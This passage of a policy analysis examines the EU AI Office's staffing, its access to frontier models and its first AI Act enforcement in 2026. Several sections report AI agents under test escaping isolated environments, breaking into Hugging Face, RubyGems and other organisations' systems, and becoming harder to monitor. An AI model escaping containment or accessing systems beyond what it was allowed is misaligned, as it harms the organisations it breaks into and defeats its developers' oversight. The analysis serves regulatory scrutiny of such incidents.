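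The Office found it much harder to fill its two senior scientific posts. The lead scientific adviser is supposed to guide all the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, especially model testing, according to the job advertisement cited by Euronews (2025). Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported in June 2024 that the Office had opened without an adviser or a head of AI safety.

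The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser for the AI Office within the EU institutions, found nobody suitable and opened the search to outsiders (MLex, *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up to external candidates*). Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until the start of August 2026. By then the post had been empty for a little over two years. Abate works on verifying and controlling systems whose behaviour is partly random, including autonomous ones (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

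The safety unit had no permanent head until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades' experience of digital policy, took the job (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). By then the code of practice was finished and providers' duties had been in force for more than four months. The Office published the code despite the vacancies, so it is hard to tell how much damage they did, but a company deciding how seriously to take its new supervisor would have noticed them.

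Abate was still on the Commission's list of panel members in November. If he holds both posts, he works for the Office while sitting on the panel meant to warn it from outside, which raises a smaller question about independence. The Commission may not have updated the list, in which case the panel has 59 members.

### Who got to test Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding security flaws, the company gave it only to 12 American technology firms and about 40 other organisations. UK AISI published its test results the following week. At that point the AI Office would not say whether it had access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

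On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee that talks with Anthropic had not given the Office access to the company's model. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model as EU considers frontier AI cybersecurity risks*, also quotes her on the Office's "analysis of the model", which must have relied on what others had written about the model or told the Office. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, promised that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

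That month OpenAI shared its GPT-5.5-Cyber model with the AI Office, businesses and governments, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. This appears to be the first public report of the Office getting access to a frontier model with advanced hacking capabilities. OpenAI gave access voluntarily, three months before anyone could have compelled it to.

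In late May, Anthropic offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Before they agreed, the US government restricted exports of the model. On 1 July the Commission admitted that the offer had not yet led to "effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

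On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version, but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1 (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026). ENISA's findings may well reach the AI Office, because the agency supports the Commission department that includes the Office. No public report has yet described the Office itself running any version of Mythos.

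The table sets this beside the British institute's access by agreement.

| Model | UK AISI | The EU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Published results in April 2026, the week after the announcement | The AI Office had no access on 6 May, and there is no report that it gained any later |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before its release on 3 September | ENISA was testing it about a week after release |
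| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No access in September, and unclear afterwards | ENISA had no access in September |

Britain did better than the EU at getting access to the first two models, without a law. The comparison on Mythos Preview is unfair to the AI Act in one respect, because the Commission had no power to demand access to a model until August. The Commission had its powers by the time Astra was released, but a European agency still saw the model later than the British did. This was predictable, since the Act doesn't require approval before release.

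The Commission may also have lacked the power to demand access to Mythos after August. Its powers cover models on the EU market, and Anthropic had never released Mythos to the general public. If any of the organisations that received it were European customers, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market. A court might take years to decide the point, by which time the model would be obsolete, so negotiating access for ENISA was probably quicker.

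The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* goes too far in presenting ENISA's access as one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was designed to create. The access came through negotiation, and ENISA does not have the Act's powers over models. The new powers may have made Anthropic more willing to settle, but the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. It also has not disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and the results could depend heavily on whether the safeguards were switched on.

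Neither the EU AI Office nor Britain's institute had access to Mythos 5.1 in September, which suggests that American policy affected access to Anthropic's best model more than any difference between British and EU law did.

### Building a place to test

The argument over security arrangements in June exposed a practical weakness. If a regulator has no secure place to run a dangerous model, the developer has a defensible reason to withhold it, because the model might leak. By then, UK AISI had been testing frontier models for more than two years.

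In September 2026 the Commission said that it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The German trade site etailment, which reported the news, said the Commission would not discuss details or particular model versions. These environments would let the AI Office repeat a company's tests without relying on the company's computers or staff. Until they are ready, the Commission will depend a good deal on others' equipment to use its right to evaluate models.

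Hungary has proposed a more intrusive approach, putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, mentions the plan and argues that access alone would not be enough, because a company also decides what "safe" means, which test result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires it to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

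A common way of recording these choices would help a small office, because officials could easily see that one company had stopped testing after a week and another after a month. The code already requires signatories to justify many of their judgements in their model reports, so her claim that they have no duty to explain them is too strong. But those reports go mainly to the AI Office, and a public taxonomy would let outside researchers make some of the comparisons.

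### Promoter and supervisor

The AI Office's structure reflects its two tasks of enforcing the AI Act and promoting European AI. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it has a safety unit, a compliance unit and four others: excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and health and life sciences. The 2024 plan had no health unit. Going by the July figures, the safety and compliance units, which handle enforcement, have 72 people, and the other four have 73.

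Even the scientific adviser, Abate, works on both "innovation and adoption" and the testing of models, according to the European Commission.

The Act's advisory bodies also divide their time. Uuk summarised two meetings in November 2026. At the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, the opening remarks covered the European AI Innovation Month and a summit on adopting AI. The Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, outlined his plans, and officials discussed helping small companies to grow and testing driverless cars. The Board also heard a briefing on technological developments, and governments exchanged information on banned practices and market surveillance. The summary mentions no discussion of enforcement against the providers of the most advanced models.

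The Advisory Forum, which has 174 members from companies, universities and civil society (Politecnico di Milano, *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum*, 2026), had met two days earlier. It heard about enforcement first, then about innovation, a law on children and a cybersecurity plan. The Office also briefed it on AI incidents and the automation of AI research. The members then discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents.

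These agendas are weak evidence of drift. The Board brings together governments that want their industries to use AI, so it was always likely to discuss adoption. The Forum heard about incidents and automated research, which suggests that the Office still thinks about catastrophic risk. Agendas also show little about how officials spend the rest of the year. The staff figures are better evidence. About half of the Office's staff work on supervision and about a quarter on systemic risk.

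There are reasonable arguments for having the AI Office both promote and supervise AI. The Commission argues that rules give people and businesses more confidence in AI, and a company is more likely to buy a product that somebody has checked. Officials who work with developers also learn how models are changing, which makes them better supervisors. And because the Office promotes European AI while most of the leading providers are American, it seldom has to promote a company whose advanced models it also supervises.

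Mistral, a European developer that governments want to succeed, is the obvious exception. If one of its models carried systemic risk and its tests were poor, the officials proposing an order against it would share a director with those promoting European AI. This arrangement would make it harder for them to convince Mistral's American competitors that they had treated the company impartially, although it does not prove that they would be lenient.

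The Office's position within the Commission creates a different problem, because its superiors also have to deal with Washington on trade. In April 2026, according to a Politico report relayed by LaCasse, officials inside the Office thought it lacked the staff and standing to respond to a major crisis.

That position also helps, because a Commission decision carries more weight with a company like Google than a small agency's would. In July 2026 the Commission announced fines of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the power of large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission was evidently prepared to anger him over competition, where it has decades of experience and many more staff than it has for AI.

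## The first use of the powers, August to December 2026

The Commission gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. By 4 December it had not fined any provider or announced formal proceedings, though it was reportedly preparing to open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had lost control of AI agents during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

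### A year of talking

The AI Office preferred to work through technical compliance dialogues with providers, which it had held since August 2025. It planned to continue them after 2 August 2026 and, "if anything, intensify" them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler remembers the Office as very cooperative during that year. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw the dialogues from the companies' side. The results of the dialogues are harder to judge. The Commission says the rules have already made providers hand over information, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

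### The incidents of the summer

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents took part, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI later confirmed that in May some of its systems had used RubyGems, a site that distributes software to programmers, to get onto the internet during testing. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its systems had only been doing harmless tasks and collecting public information.

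At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes this to a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, which gave the model real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had also accessed three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

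OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July disclosures before they told the public. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, relaying Reuters, quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in "has been silence". At the time, the Commission was still a few days from having the power to compel an answer.

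### The requests of August

Sources disagree about when the Office sent the first requests. Mätzler gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm deals with the Office on behalf of providers and 29 August was a Saturday, an odd day to send formal letters. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen also posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. An AFP report carried by Boursorama (2026) says the Commission gave further details on Tuesday 1 September.

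Sources disagree about how many companies had to answer questions about safety. AFP reported that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. According to Mondaq, the figure covers only the copyright requests, which went to providers that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues.

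Mondaq's version is the most precise and best fits the small number of companies that make models with systemic risk. The Office would struggle to find 30 that owe the duties in Article 55. Mätzler adds that these providers received extra questions about that article, which suggests that many companies got a basic set of questions and a smaller group got the ones about catastrophic risk. The Commission has not published the list, so the size of the smaller group is unknown.

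The copyright requests match the Office's stated policy of trying dialogue first, since they went to companies that had stayed away from the dialogues. The safety requests, however, went to companies that had been talking to the Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient.

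The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models after release. On security, the Office asked among other things whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These questions are directly relevant to the summer's incidents, but they concern a company's general practice, so a provider could answer by describing its precautions without explaining how they had failed in July.

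### What Brussels did not know

On 9 October Virkkunen opened the special meeting on loss-of-control incidents held by the European Commission's Scientific Panel. The same day, the Swiss news agency AWP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the requests. Virkkunen said that companies' warnings about their own products might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

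Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. This was accurate in the everyday sense, because officials were asking questions, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. The report led some other outlets to suggest that the Commission had gone further than it actually had.

In November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent both companies more questions on Friday 6 November, this time about the incidents themselves. ECO reported her remarks in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

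According to Uuk, who summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question may matter most for the reporting duty, because a company cannot reliably report what its agents do if it cannot reliably monitor them.

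Bloomberg dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October. Virkkunen's date is more reliable, since she is responsible for the Office and spoke only days after it sent the questions. KultureGeek says each company received two requests in total and the Commission had the replies on 24 November. If so, the two requests were probably those of August and November, and the October reports were late accounts of the first.

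The RubyGems case shows why the Commission had gaps in its knowledge. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about it, although the Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. The headline treats this as a breach of the Act, but the article notes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

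OpenAI would have a reasonable defence. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and four days without new registrations on a software site is hard to describe as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission could argue that the malicious files seriously harmed property, but it would need to show that OpenAI's agents caused the damage. The code of practice sets a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's narrower definition takes precedence. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

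The Commission can also learn about incidents from whistleblowers. It opened a confidential channel for them when enforcement began, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported. The chairs of the code's safety chapter had asked for one in 2025. An engineer who sees an agent escape can now tell the Office even if the company decides the law does not require a report.

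### Proceedings in December or January

In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

The spokesperson did not contradict the report, because the Commission could plan to open proceedings without having opened any. It had still not opened any by 4 December. Opening proceedings would commit officials to building a case that a court could review, but it would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

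Supporters of the Act had been asking for more than letters. In July Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". That period ends on 2 February 2027 at the latest, so proceedings in January would just fall within it. In November the open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and others urged the Commission to follow the requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

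The Commission also has reasons to be careful. It has few specialists, President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and losing a first case in court would weaken every later request. The Commission would lose little by waiting a month to read the replies properly.

### What a company has to answer

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. Mondaq describes the same arrangement for the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus placed under the Office's supervision.

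For models, Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with it, up to the usual ceiling. Virkkunen read the rules the same way before enforcement began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that she said in a June answer to a member of the European Parliament that requests for information "will become mandatory" in August.

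A provider of a general-purpose model probably cannot ignore one of these letters just because of its title. But if the Commission fined a company for not replying, the company's lawyers would quote the title and argue that it had reason to think a reply was optional. They might at least get the fine reduced, because the Commission can punish only intentional or negligent conduct. The Commission could avoid this argument by dropping the word "simple" from its next letters.

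A refusal would also give the Office grounds to evaluate the model, and would probably make formal proceedings more likely. Under the Court of Justice's competition case law, however, the Commission can demand facts and existing documents but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law. The same principle would probably apply here. OpenAI might therefore have to state how many agents escaped and hand over its test records, but not to admit that its containment was inadequate.

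There is no report that either company refused. Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the first round.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The harder problem is whether the Commission can do anything with the answers. Constantin notes that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond its reach. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The duties on general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the EU market.
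2. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point.
3. The models that broke into other organisations were under test and had not reached the market.
4. So the Act did not apply to them when the incidents happened.

If the first three statements are true, the conclusion follows. Each of them is open to challenge, some more than others.

**Placing on the market.** Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, supports the lawyers on the general rule that the obligations should apply once a model is on the market. Under the recital, a company that keeps a model for itself is exempt only if it uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

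Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that keeping a model in-house does not necessarily put it outside the Act. She points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. The issue will matter more as companies use unreleased models to build the next ones.

However, the OpenAI agents were taking part in an evaluation, which is different from using a model internally for real work, such as writing a company's software every day. Under Recital 97, the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, and Article 3(63) contains the same exclusion. Because only the article is binding, the word "always" in the recital cannot override its exclusion.

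Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model from the Act until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but testing in real-world conditions remains covered. Although OpenAI's agents reached the real world, this exception probably does not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

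Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This exemption would be the stronger defence if it applied, because it also covers the model's output. But a company that uses an internal research model to improve products it sells would find it hard to show that science was the model's only purpose.

The Commission can cite Article 55 against these exemptions. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave a word in a law without effect, and a complete exemption for development would seem to leave "development" without any.

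The critics answer that a provider could owe the duty only from release, but then have to show that it had dealt with risks that arose earlier, such as harmful material in the training data. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, reads the Act in much the same way. He told AFP that developers must "have addressed" safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and pointed out that the recent incidents happened during testing. On this reading, the word "development" still has meaning, but the duty would not cover a model that was never released.

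The notification rule in Article 52 is better evidence for the Commission's position, because a provider may have to notify the Commission of a model before training has finished. The legislators evidently wanted at least one duty to start before release. This makes it harder to argue that nothing in the Act applies to an unfinished model, though it does not prove that the duty to mitigate risks also starts before release.

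Whether the models were on the market depends on facts that only the companies and perhaps the Office know. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If OpenAI was testing a new version of something it already sold in Europe, the Commission could say that the model was on the market and that Article 2(8) no longer applied. The same applies to Anthropic if any Claude model in its tests was already on sale. This argument is hardest to make for the internal research model, unless it came from the same pre-training run as a released one.

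### Two versions of the Commission's answer

The Commission has defended its authority in two slightly inconsistent ways. It told Soares that the obligations apply from the start of the main pre-training run until the provider retires the model. Under this interpretation, a provider could break the law by testing a dangerous agent in a badly secured environment, even if the agent never escaped.

Other statements are narrower. Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase", but only if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

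The official's narrower version would leave ordinary research alone, but it is harder to defend in court than the lifecycle version. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not end when something goes wrong, and a company would have no legal duty to contain its agents until they had escaped, so the rule would do little to prevent accidents. The lifecycle version conflicts more openly with the exemption, but it gives Article 55 a clear purpose and lets companies know in advance what they have to do.

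The Commission might also rely on the Act's provision on effects in Europe. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reads the Act as covering AI systems and general-purpose models whose outputs are used in the EU. But the relevant paragraph of Article 2 mentions only systems, and a company is not using an agent's output in any normal sense when the agent breaks into its network. The November question about where incidents had affected the EU suggests officials know they must show a European effect whichever argument they choose.

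Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act, reject the Commission's reading altogether. They argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected". Benifei's doubts about the Act's scope carry some weight because he generally wants it enforced more firmly, although the four lawmakers were also arguing for reviving the liability rules that the Commission had withdrawn.

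Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He traces the problem to the Act's form as product legislation, which is built around the moment when a company places something on the market. An agent can do damage before that moment. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar criticism of the Act as a whole, arguing that it tacitly assumes officials can draw a boundary around a model at deployment and that its risks will then stay fairly stable.

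The Commission has a good case for models that were already on the market or that the provider later released, because Article 55 then applies and expressly mentions development. Its case is much weaker for a research model that the company never intended to release, which may be the type most involved at Hugging Face. Only the Court of Justice can settle this, and it would need a contested decision to do so.

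### The dates and the remedies

Timing is another difficulty, though it has attracted less attention. The RubyGems case dates from May and the Hugging Face break-in from July, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents before the end of July. The providers already had duties under the Act by then, but Article 101, which allows the fines, did not apply until 2 August. EU law does not allow a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence. A company could therefore argue that it cannot be fined for a failure that ended before 2 August.

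The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on what the companies did afterwards. If a provider still had poor containment in September, or still had not reported a serious incident it knew about, the breach continued after the fines came into force. The November questions about how the companies had changed their security since the incidents would help officials establish this.

Even in a successful case, the powers that sound most severe might not achieve much. The Commission can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, but an internal model is not available to anyone. Pandit noted that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators spell out what they might require instead, such as keeping models off the internet until the company has fixed the safety problem. Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider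 to reduce a risk, and such an order would address the cause of the summer's incidents more directly than a fine.

Pandit also wants officials to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their promises under the code of practice, including the promise to reassess risks after a serious incident. A signatory that ignored the code would lose its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act. The Office could ask for the records without first settling the argument about testing.

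### How fast the Digital Services Act moved

The Commission has enforced a new technology law before. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, later that year. The table shows days counted from the start of the Commission's powers under each law.

| Step | X, under the Digital Services Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, under the AI Act |
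|---|---|---|
| Powers begin | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First request for information | 12 October 2023 (day 48) | 24 August 2026 (day 22) |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 (day 115) | None by 4 December 2026 (day 124) |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 (day 322) | None |
| Fine | 5 December 2025 (day 833) | None |

The AI Office sent its first requests in less than half the time, but it had already gone longer without opening a case than the Commission did with X. If it opens proceedings at the end of January 2027, it will have taken 182 days, which is slower but not by enough to show reluctance. Anyone could see what was on X, whereas most of the evidence about an escaped agent is in the developer's own records. The Commission also did not have to prove that the Digital Services Act applied to X.

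The later dates are more discouraging. The Commission fined X €120 million almost two years after opening the case, and the fine concerned the design of its verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. The part of the case about illegal content, which had prompted the first request, was still open. At that speed, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028, by which time the models involved will be long out of date.

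Cases can end sooner if the company wants to settle. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and 105 days later it accepted TikTok's binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The AI Act allows similar commitments. A comparable remedy would be a promise to keep agents off the open internet during tests, with outside checks. Both companies have reason to want such tests to go better.

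The Commission can also use the Digital Services Act directly against some AI products. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Act would not have helped with Hugging Face, because it covers what happens on online services, not how a developer tests its agents.

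### What the Americans and the British did

In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that he was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and a coalition of Republican attorneys general was doing the same, according to a Politico report relayed by 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*. The attorneys general can use state law to demand documents. California also has a frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to report certain safety incidents. Virkkunen mentioned the state investigations in Lisbon when journalists asked what the Commission might do next.

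The American institute had no such role. It helped write October's voluntary guidance on responding to such incidents, but it cannot require a company to explain one.

UK AISI was in the same position. In its own controlled tests in July, it had recorded AI agents taking unauthorised actions, the behaviour behind the incidents. But it could not order OpenAI to say how many of the company's agents had reached British systems, and would have had to rely on OpenAI to volunteer the number.
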